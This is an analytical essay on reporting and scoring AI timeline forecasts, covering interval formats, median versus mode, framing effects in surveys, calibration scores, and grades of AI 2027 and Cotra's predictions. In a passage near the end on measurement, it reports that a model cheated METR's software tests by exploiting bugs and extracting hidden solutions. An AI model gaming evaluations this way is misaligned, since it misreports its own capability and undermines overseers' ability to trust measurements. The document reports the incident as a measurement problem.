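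For step 4, R and D both vary in the next table, while H0 is fixed at 4 hours. The second column uses lognormals for both. The third replaces the normal distribution of log R with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the fourth replaces the lognormal D with a normal g. Each replacement keeps its input's 10th and 90th percentiles the same. The waits are approximate and exclude any separate probability that automation never happens.

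| Percentile of the wait | Both lognormal | Student t for log R | Normal g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 20 months | 19 months | 19 months |
| 50th | 55 months | 56 months | 48 months |
| 90th | 126 months | 128 months | 122 months |
| 95th | 157 months | 161 months | 190 months |
| 99th | 234 months | 253 months | never |

Changing the distribution family for R raises its 99th percentile from 59,000 working years to 5.8 million, but moves the 99th percentile of the wait by only 19 months. Changing the family for growth moves the wait's 95th percentile by almost three years and leaves it with no 99th percentile. It also shortens the median wait by seven months, because the symmetric curve has a faster central growth rate. A forecaster who stated a median for D should keep it, and that requires a skewed distribution for g.

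The 80% interval hardly depends on either choice, so a forecaster with these inputs can report it without defending a particular distribution family. That would change if step 2 produced a sizable probability that the work is never automated. A 5% probability would move the 90th percentile from 126 months to about 155, a larger shift than either change of family causes.

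## Reporting the interval for an event a few years away

Forecasters often report an 80% interval as a year with a margin, such as "2029 plus or minus two years". For an event a few years away, this is misleading because it allows the same error in both directions. The event can't happen before today, so it can come at most a few years before the median, but nothing limits how late it can be.

### Stating the wait as a ratio

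Suppose that at the start of January 2027 a forecaster estimates a median wait of 3 years, with an *uncertainty factor* of 2.2 in each direction. Dividing and multiplying the median by that factor gives an 80% interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 years. The median date is then the end of 2029, and the interval runs from May 2028 to August 2033. It extends 20 months before the median and 43 months after it.

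Counted from January 2027, three years plus or minus two runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2031. If the wait is lognormal, this range holds 76% of the probability, which is close to an 80% interval. But the event has a 4% chance of coming before the range and a 20% chance of coming after it, so a reader who assumes 10% on each side will underestimate the chance of a late arrival by half. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation is no better, because it puts 7% of its probability before the starting date.

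Ratios suit these forecasts because the wait is a number of doublings multiplied by a doubling time, so a doubling time 50% longer than expected makes any wait 50% longer. Ratios also make it possible to compare forecasts with very different medians. Toby Ord's *broad timelines* (2026) gives two examples. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, about 12 years away, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks is 2030, about 4 years away, with an interval from 1 year to more than 25. Ord's interval is decades wider, but both intervals start at a quarter of the median wait. Ord's ends at about 8 times the median wait and Kokotajlo's at more than 6 times, so they disagree much more about the median than about how uncertain it is.

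The early and late ends of the interval can differ from the middle estimate by different factors. The simulation with Lifland's inputs and a 4-hour starting horizon gave 20, 55 and 126 months, so the middle estimate is 2.8 times the early one, and the late estimate is 2.3 times the middle one.

A forecaster should publish both the ratio and the dates. Readers can't interpret a ratio without knowing the date the wait starts from, and people who plan budgets or laws need dates.

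### Median, mean and mode

The *mode* is the most likely value, where the distribution peaks. The *mean* is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Both equal the median in a bell curve, but in a typical right-skewed distribution the mode is earlier than the median and the mean is later. For a lognormal wait with median m,

mode = m × e^(−σ²), mean = m × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the wait's natural logarithm. An uncertainty factor of k corresponds to σ = ln(k)/1.28. The table applies this to a median of 3 years.

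| Uncertainty factor | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance that the event comes before the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 years | 3 years | 3.2 years | 38% |
| 2.2 | 2.1 years | 3 years | 3.6 years | 27% |
| 4 | 0.9 years | 3 years | 5.4 years | 14% |

If a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, the mode, or most likely date, moves earlier. Anyone who follows only the mode would then think the forecaster expects the event sooner.

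The mean, by contrast, depends heavily on the late tail, where forecasters know least, and a small chance of near-zero growth can make it infinite. It is useful mainly for estimating costs that build up steadily during the wait.

Ord argues against giving any single number for a distribution as wide as Kokotajlo's. Almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean 3 to 5, but Kokotajlo sees a 10% chance that the system arrives within a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. If a forecast must give a single date, the median is the best choice, because it divides the probability evenly and hardly depends on the tail. Ord also points out that Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, though Kokotajlo sees only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then.

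A related problem arises when a scenario writer always chooses the mode, or most likely outcome. Lifland told AXRP that such a scenario will never include a dramatic event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. Over three years, that event has a 67% chance of happening at least once.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's work on benchmarks and gaps. The scenario came out two months later with 2027 still in its title. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode and that changing the year would be annoying. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly. Lifland's median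 at the time was 2031.

When the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists three errors in the coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Some compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the date the new model produces when every input is at its median. Several presented the default date on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs.

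Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that both forecasts had moved later by years, but they measured the change from the year in the title, which made a revision of two uncertain forecasts look like the failure of a confident one. A reader of the project's blog made the same comparison, between 2027 and 2031, and reported trusting the forecasters somewhat less because of such a large delay.

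The project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. Its members wrote to each publication. According to a comment on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one publication replied, and it denied any error.

Readers can also confuse the date calculated from median inputs with the median of the simulated dates. The two can differ, just as the sum of the medians of Lifland's six gaps differed from the median of their total.

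In the comments on *broad timelines*, one reader called it slightly disingenuous to name a scenario after the mode. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that using the mode is acceptable if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. This rule is sensible for a scenario, which has to happen in some year. But a title has no room for the explanation, so the median and interval should appear next to it wherever people will quote it.

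### Asking for dates or for probabilities

A forecaster can report the date by which the event reaches a given probability, or the probability that it happens by a given date. In the three-year example, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are May 2028, the end of 2029 and August 2033. The same distribution gives a 25% chance by the end of 2028, 68% by the end of 2030 and 96% by the end of 2035. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, but people give different answers depending on which one a survey asks for.

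*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces two questions from a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. One is how likely high-level machine intelligence is to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The other is how many years it will be until there is a 10% chance that it exists, and the same for other probabilities.

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers using the same two question forms, showing each researcher only one (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance 34 years ahead for researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years, but 17 years ahead for those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

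Earlier surveys had found the same effect, with the fixed-year form always producing later dates. The years offered may suggest to respondents which dates are reasonable, but this is a guess. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got a combined date of 2047.

The description of the milestone had an even larger effect. When the survey asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The AI Futures Project takes such results as a sign that most experts have not thought deeply about these forecasts. That is plausible for surveys, but the way a question is asked may affect careful forecasters too. A factor-of-two effect is almost as large as the uncertainty factor of 2.2 in the example, so it could move a median most of the way to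 one end of the interval. Answering in both forms takes little effort, and a forecaster whose answers conflict should resolve the conflict before publishing.

Probabilities by fixed years are usually more helpful to readers who have to plan. Ord converts Kokotajlo's distribution into US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

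Giving probabilities for fixed years also shows which part of a forecast has changed. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from about 50% to 45%. A year without a dramatic jump made very early dates less likely in his view but hardly changed his forecast for the following decade. A median alone would have shown a short delay but not the larger drop in the probability for 2029.

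### Open ends and conditions

Some intervals have no stated upper end. In Lifland and Jurkovic's table for April 2025, Lifland's overall forecast and that of the FutureSearch forecasters both end in ">2050".

A forecaster can honestly leave the upper end of the interval open when at least 10% of the probability lies beyond any date they can defend, or on the milestone never arriving. But readers can't tell whether ">2050" means 2051 or 2200. According to a commenter on *broad timelines*, the 90th percentiles for artificial superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's forecasts are 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2165 for Lifland.

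Reporting the probability beyond the cut-off solves this problem. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Taken alone, that figure would put the 90th percentile before 2050, so the interval would have an end date. In the version that Ord describes, at least 10% of the probability lies beyond 2050, so the interval has no end date. The two intervals look like different kinds of forecast, although the probability beyond 2050 may have grown by only four percentage points.

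Readers also need to know a forecast's conditions to interpret its date. The AI Futures Project admitted in its mid-2026 update that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had been assuming no slowdowns. The project now assumes none when it gives dates, which it considers more informative than estimating how likely slowdowns are.

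That is a reasonable division of labour, because a specialist in benchmarks may know little about politics. Readers can put a slowdown back themselves. Suppose there is a 30% chance that development stops for a full year before the milestone in the three-year example. The probability of arrival by the end of 2029 is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 43%,

because a one-year stop leaves only two years of progress by that date. The median moves about four months later.

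The forecaster should also state how much of a slowdown would break the condition. A pause of a few weeks at one company makes no visible difference to an interval five years wide. If any pause voids the forecast, the forecaster can excuse almost every miss. A threshold such as "no more than six months of lost training in total" avoids this.

### From the model's interval to an all-things-considered one

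Many forecasters adjust a model's output for whatever they think it misses and publish the result as an *all-things-considered* forecast. In December 2025, the model with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. His adjusted forecast had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085.

Lifland stretched the whole distribution, by a somewhat larger factor at the late end. Measured from the end of 2025, the median wait rose from about 4.9 years to 6.5, a factor of 1.3, and the 90th percentile rose from 36 years to 59, a factor of 1.6. The change to the tail looks much larger in dates, because the 90th percentile moved 23 years and the median less than two.

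He gave two main reasons for the later median. He again allowed for mistakes he did not know about, though fewer than before because the group had tested the new model better. He also thought a shortage of training data could hold progress back, whereas the model assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms.

Some adjustments make the date earlier. Lifland's January 2026 median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was a year and a half earlier than his model's, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened both tails, which put his probability of AGI by the end of 2026 at 9%.

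The case for widening rests on the fact that a simulation varies a model's inputs but not its structure. If the structure may also be wrong, and the two errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add. Suppose the example's factor of 2.2 covers only the inputs, and the forecaster thinks that the model as a whole could be off by a factor of 2. The combined uncertainty factor is

exp(√((ln 2.2)² + (ln 2)²)) = 2.9,

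so the 80% interval grows from 1.4–6.6 years to about 1.0–8.6.

Past revisions suggest that a factor of 2 is modest. Lifland's corrections of May 2025 lengthened the median wait in his time-horizon forecast, counted from April 2025, by a factor of 1.6. The move from the superexponential version of the old model to the new model of December 2025 lengthened it by a factor of almost 4. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

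The objection to widening the interval by hand is that it hides judgment. The AI Futures Project argues for models because they weigh considerations openly instead of "implicitly and all in our head", and a final adjustment by hand brings back some of that implicit judgment. Lifland explains the later median in his post but gives no separate reason for the extra 23 years at the upper end, and refers readers to a supplement for the full list of adjustments. Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, which nobody else can check. A commenter asked why anyone should trust forecasters who say they are following the model over their own intuition, and wanted small predictions that people could test before 2031. Very wide intervals make forecasts even harder to test, since almost no outcome can contradict them.

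This is a reason to show the adjustment, but only a weak reason not to make it. An unadjusted interval also relies on judgment, because it assumes that the model's structure is exactly right, and the revisions above show that this is usually false. Lifland and Jurkovic printed their models' intervals and their overall forecasts in one table, so readers could see how far judgment had moved the dates. Adding the size of each adjustment and the reason for it would let a critic reject one adjustment and keep the rest.

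### Moving the interval as time passes

An old forecast gives some probability to dates that have since gone by. Lifland's time-horizon interval of April 2025 began in October 2025, so at least 10% of that distribution now lies in the past. If F(t) is the original probability of arrival within t years, and s years have passed without the event, the updated probability is

P(T ≤ t, given T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

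This removes the probability assigned to dates that have passed and scales up the rest. The next table applies it to the three-year example, assuming the forecaster learns only that the event has not happened.

| Date of update | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | May 2028 | End of 2029 | August 2033 |
| January 2028 | July 2028 | February 2030 | September 2033 |
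| January 2029 | April 2029 | August 2030 | April 2034 |
| January 2030 | March 2030 | July 2031 | April 2035 |

The median date moves later by a month in the first year and by almost eleven months in the third, because each year that passes without the event rules out more probability than the year before. The interval stays about five years wide while the median wait falls from 36 months to 18, so the forecast becomes less certain relative to the time left.

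Forecasters normally learn more than this, since they can see how fast horizons are growing. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast more certain. The reply was that uncertainty should shrink on average, but could easily grow if the date moved later. Variances behave in the same way:

Var(T) = average of Var(T | data) + Var(average of T | data).

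The last term cannot be negative, so the variance left after seeing the data is, on average, no larger than before. Particular data can still increase it.

Suppose the three-year wait consists of 9 doublings at 4 months each, and the uncertainty factor stays at 2.2. If the next year goes as expected, 6 doublings remain, the median wait is 2 years, and the interval narrows from 5.2 years to 3.5. If horizons instead double every 8 months that year, 7.5 doublings remain. A forecaster who then revises the doubling time to 6 months has a median wait of 3.75 years and an interval 6.5 years wide. The interval could also widen because, according to the AI Futures Project, computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so each remaining doubling could take longer.

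A good forecaster's probability that the event will happen by a fixed date should not change on average, because any expected change should already be in the current forecast. For example, the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 50% to 48% if 2027 passes without the event, but the 4% chance that the event happens that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, balances the fall. The median date can be expected to change, since it moves later whenever a year passes without the event, as the table shows.

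Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025, when he kept his model's median but wrote that he expected his next update to be towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did move his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of the reasons were new, including METR's revised measurements and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6, so he could not have made the whole change in advance. His median wait shrank by a factor of about 1.6, after allowing for the three months that had passed. An uncertainty factor of 1.5 is too narrow for a forecaster whose median can move that far in one quarter.

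### A forecast in six lines

The following report uses invented numbers. It starts from the three-year example, widens the uncertainty factor from 2.2 to 2.9 and adds a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives.

1. The milestone is an automated coder, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
2. The forecast dates from 1 January 2027 and assumes that deliberate pauses cost the leading companies no more than six months of training in total.
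3. The median is early 2030, with an 80% interval from January 2028 to spring 2038, so the median wait of 3.2 years could be 2.9 times shorter or 3.6 times longer.
4. The probability of arrival is 29% by the end of 2028, 61% by the end of 2030 and 86% by the end of 2035, and the remaining 14% includes 5% for never.
5. The model alone gives the end of 2029, with an interval from May 2028 to August 2033, and the forecaster widened it because the model's structure could be wrong by a factor of 2.
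6. The next update is due in April 2027, and a doubling time above 6 months would move the median later and widen the interval.

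## Checking intervals against what happened

One miss says little about a forecaster's 80% intervals, because well-calibrated ones miss one time in five. Judging a forecaster requires many intervals, a scoring rule and measurable outcomes. Records from software projects show that people's intervals are usually far too narrow. So far, only a handful of outcomes are available for checking AI forecasts, and most of those depend on the same few models.

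### Calibration, sharpness and the interval score

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For 80% intervals, this means a *hit rate* (the share of intervals that contain the outcome) of about 80%. Forecasts also need *sharpness*, which means narrow intervals, because someone could reach 80% by giving four thousand-year intervals for every one-day interval. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, describes the aim as "maximizing informativeness subject to calibration".

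The *interval score* combines the two. For an 80% interval from l to u,

score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval),

and a lower score is better. The 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the probability left outside the interval, so the multiplier for a 60% interval is 5. This choice rewards honesty. Moving the late end back by a month always adds one month to the width, but it saves ten months if the outcome is later still. The two effects cancel when the chance of a later outcome is 10%, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles they believe.

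Suppose two forecasters both expect an event in 3 years, one with an uncertainty factor of 1.5 and the other with a factor of 2.2.

| Event arrives after | Score for 2 to 4.5 years | Score for 1.4 to 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 8 years | 37.5 | 19.2 |

If the wait is lognormal with a factor of 2.2, the wide interval scores 8.1 on average and the narrow one about 10, where lower is better. But the narrow interval gets the better score 59% of the time, so the overconfident forecaster will often score better on a single event.

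### Scoring a date that has not arrived

Nobody can calculate an interval score for an automated coder's arrival date until one exists, but a forecaster who gave probabilities for fixed years can be scored as each year arrives. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event has happened, 0 if it hasn't), so lower is better. If there is no automated coder by then, the adjusted forecast scores 0.36 and the model 0.49. If there is one, they score 0.16 and 0.09. The adjustment improves the expected score if the true probability is below 65%.

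A *censored likelihood* uses the whole distribution and can be updated at any time. If the event happened at time t, the score is the probability density the forecast gave to t. If the event has not happened after s years, the score is 1 − F(s), the probability the forecast gave to a longer wait, including any chance that the event never happens. Higher scores are better. After two years without the event, the narrow forecast in the example scores 0.90 and the wide one 0.75. After six years, the narrow one scores 0.014 and the wide one 0.13, so the evidence favours the wide forecast by a factor of nine.

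A forecaster who says an event will never happen has a perfect score until it does. Rankings based on unresolved questions are therefore provisional and favour late forecasts at first.

### How narrow people's intervals are

In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken compared developers' estimates of minimum and maximum effort with the hours the work took. They also cite Connolly and Dean's 1997 study of student programmers, which is in the first row of the table.

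| Who gave the intervals | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student programmers, on small tasks | 98% | 60% |
| 13 student projects, 195 activities | 90% | 62% |
| 3 industrial projects, 49 activities | A miss "very unlikely" | 21%, 33% and 44% |
| 20 professionals, on one project | 90% | 10% |
| The same professionals in 5 teams | 90% | 40% |

The industrial sample is small because companies rarely keep the necessary records. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% had used intervals, but only three projects had logged the actual effort in a form that allowed a comparison. Most developers therefore could not check how often the actual effort fell outside their intervals. In one of the three projects, the average interval needed to be more than eight times as wide to contain 90% of the outcomes.

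The 10% hit rate is less conclusive than it looks because all 20 professionals estimated the same project, which had taken about 2,400 hours, so their estimates were not independent tests. The project's leader recalled no exceptional problems, but if the project ran long for any reason, all the professionals would miss together. Teams did better because discussion raised their central estimates, while their intervals stayed about as wide as the individuals' intervals.

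People also seem to ignore the confidence level they are given. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to estimate one programming task and give an interval with a confidence level of 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the other groups. If errors followed a normal distribution, a 99% interval should have been almost four times as wide as a 50% one.

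Managers may give developers little reason to state their confidence accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals two imaginary developers who had given identical effort ranges for five tasks. One developer had claimed 60% confidence and the other 90%, and three of the five ranges contained the actual effort. Overcoming Bias' *Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers* reports that participants thought the first developer knew more about uncertainty, by 23 to 3, but that the overconfident one knew more about the tasks, by 15 to 11. A split of 15 to 11 could easily be chance, so the title overstates the result, but the accurate developer gained no reputation for competence.

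Feedback can improve calibration, but slowly. In another experiment, 12 software professionals gave 90% intervals for the effort in 30 completed maintenance tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their intervals contained the actual effort for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. If errors are roughly normal, the intervals needed to be 1.8 times as wide for the first ten tasks and 1.25 times as wide for the last ten to reach 90%. Widening the interval for a wait by the same ratios on a log scale would change an uncertainty factor of 2.2 to 4.1 or 2.7. People forecasting AI may not be overconfident to the same degree, but they can't get feedback on 30 similar forecasts before forecasting a milestone years away.

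Training in choosing minimum and maximum values had a smaller effect in Connolly and Dean's study, raising the hit rate from 60% to about 70%. It may also help if a manager names a number of hours and asks how likely the work is to exceed it, instead of asking for a range at a fixed confidence. Some evidence from software estimation favours this form. The equivalent in forecasting automation is to ask how likely the work is to be automated by a given year.

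### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
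| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These medians were fairly accurate for benchmarks but poor for effects outside the laboratory. We cannot use them to check any individual's intervals, because a group's median can be accurate even when all its members are overconfident.

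An outdated starting value caused some of the revenue miss. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the starting value by two or three. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion, which was too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

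### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by 31 December, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, which she put at about 40 hours "in reality".

About a month later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. A lognormal distribution fitted to her January percentiles puts the probability of 100 hours or more at about 1%, so by her revised judgment the January interval was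 far too narrow.

The 12-hour estimate alone did not justify such a large change. Cotra's median implied a doubling roughly every six months, which would have put a February model at about 6.5 hours, inside METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. She relied more on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that agents had written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

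The newest result is closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that METR's November update puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the outcome so far is at the upper end of her January range and less than half of her revised guess. But the year isn't over, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated only public models, and METR has changed its tasks since January, as Cotra expected.

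Horizons are easier to score in doublings than in hours. Her 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide, so it scores 1.4 if the outcome is 40 hours. It would score 8.0 if the outcome were 100 hours. An interval of 10 to 100 hours would score 3.3 for either outcome.

Other forecasts from the same period were also low. Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026* includes a rough poll of METR's staff. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. A 40-hour horizon exceeds both thresholds. Even staff at the organisation that measures the horizons underestimated them, although events with a 29% chance happen fairly often.

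Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks better. She expected it to rise from 154 to 169 during the year. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 161 in August and growing by 15 points a year, which implies about 167 in December. She was therefore close on general capability but misjudged how it would translate into task length in hours.

### The expert panel

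Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which respondents forecast the longest *80%* horizon by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 among the public.

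On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median and left the experts' forecast only 10% higher, with more than seven months to go. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from then on, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of the year. (Earlier calculations used 4 hours for this model, which makes their dates less than two months too early.)

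The panel's medians implied a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original long-run figure, although the trend since 2023 was already faster. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours, and the median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would have reached 8 hours in November 2026. METR's usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons gives a similar result, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. Both results are estimates rather than measurements, and Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was much shorter than the usual ratio would predict.

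### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* made many numerical predictions for 2025. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The components differed widely. OpenAI's revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score rose to only 74.5%. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this grade was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the *start* of the scenario.

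The total also depends on how the graders combine the components. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the AI Futures Project considered less important than capability. The grade for the time horizon also depends on which trajectory it is compared with. The time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group had published, which contained an error.

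In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, and used 75% as a single figure. Part of the increase may come from dropping old predictions from the grading, including predicted benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had been too high. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

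The scenario was faster than the forecasters' own medians, so a pace below 100% does not mean that they did badly. Lifland's 2031 median for AGI implied that events would move at roughly half the scenario's pace. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace is faster than that.

Newer evidence is mixed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that progress is several months ahead of the scenario, because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, while the scenario had AI software research running 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR measured growth in benchmark scores at one company, whereas the scenario's figure is for research speed. Naam reaches the opposite conclusion because he compares the scenario with real work inside OpenAI, where horizons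 are far shorter.

The end of 2026 will be a harder test of the horizon forecast itself. A central trajectory at the scenario's speed has the 80% horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. In May, the measured horizon was 5.3 doublings short of that, so it would have had to double every six or seven weeks to get there on time.

### When the outcome is uncertain too

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, as large as the uncertainty in Cotra's January forecast. If the best model's true horizon were her median of 24 hours, an error of that size would put METR's published figure outside her range of 15–40 hours about 45% of the time. A forecast of the *reported* value should include this measurement error. Adding the two variances widens her range to about 12–50 hours.

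METR's Joel Becker put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, but said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Questions about the *longest* reported horizon also introduce an upward bias, because a model is more likely to rank first if METR overestimated its horizon.

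How a test is scored can matter even more than the choice of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests and extracted hidden solutions. Depending on how METR counted those attempts, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR considered neither figure reliable. Cotra's range would score 3.5 against the lower figure and over 15 against the higher one.

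A good question therefore states in advance what happens if the measure changes. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* counts results from a new set of tasks only if the set is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old ones of the same length. Its traders gave a 17% chance to a doubling time between 3.5 and 4 months, a range that contains both the market's median and the 3.6 months Faisal reports. But trading continues as METR publishes results, so these probabilities may already reflect the answer.

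These outcomes also can't yet show which of the two growth curves that start from 15 minutes in March 2025 is more accurate, because the measurement error is too large. Without research speed-ups, constant doublings give an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours in May 2026 and the 10% curve gives 2.9 hours, both well within a factor of two of METR's 3.1 hours. By late November, the curves give about 6 and 14 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's result suggests a horizon between them, at 7 to 10 hours.

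### Few outcomes, and related ones

Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably would not, and gave each prediction about an 80% chance of being right. If her probabilities are correct and the results are independent, she still has a 12% chance of getting six or fewer of the ten right. Someone whose "80%" predictions come true only 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right. Telling these two forecasters apart reliably takes about 30 independent outcomes.

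AI outcomes are far from independent. If n outcomes have an average correlation ρ, they contain about as much information about the hit rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten outcomes are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Farmer and Lafond could hindcast 53 technologies, but most AI forecasts depend on one trend.

This happened in early 2026. The models that surprised Cotra also led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 as significantly above expectations, and Claude Opus 4.6 as above expectations again, even after the first surprise. These misses are closer to one event that several people failed to expect than to separate mistakes by several forecasters.

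Forecasters can learn more from questions whose answers depend on different things. In the 2025 survey, respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, and underestimated Cybench scores and revenue. Misses in both directions are harder to attribute to one unexpected model, so a record covering all four topics is a better test of a forecaster's intervals than the same number of questions about time horizons.
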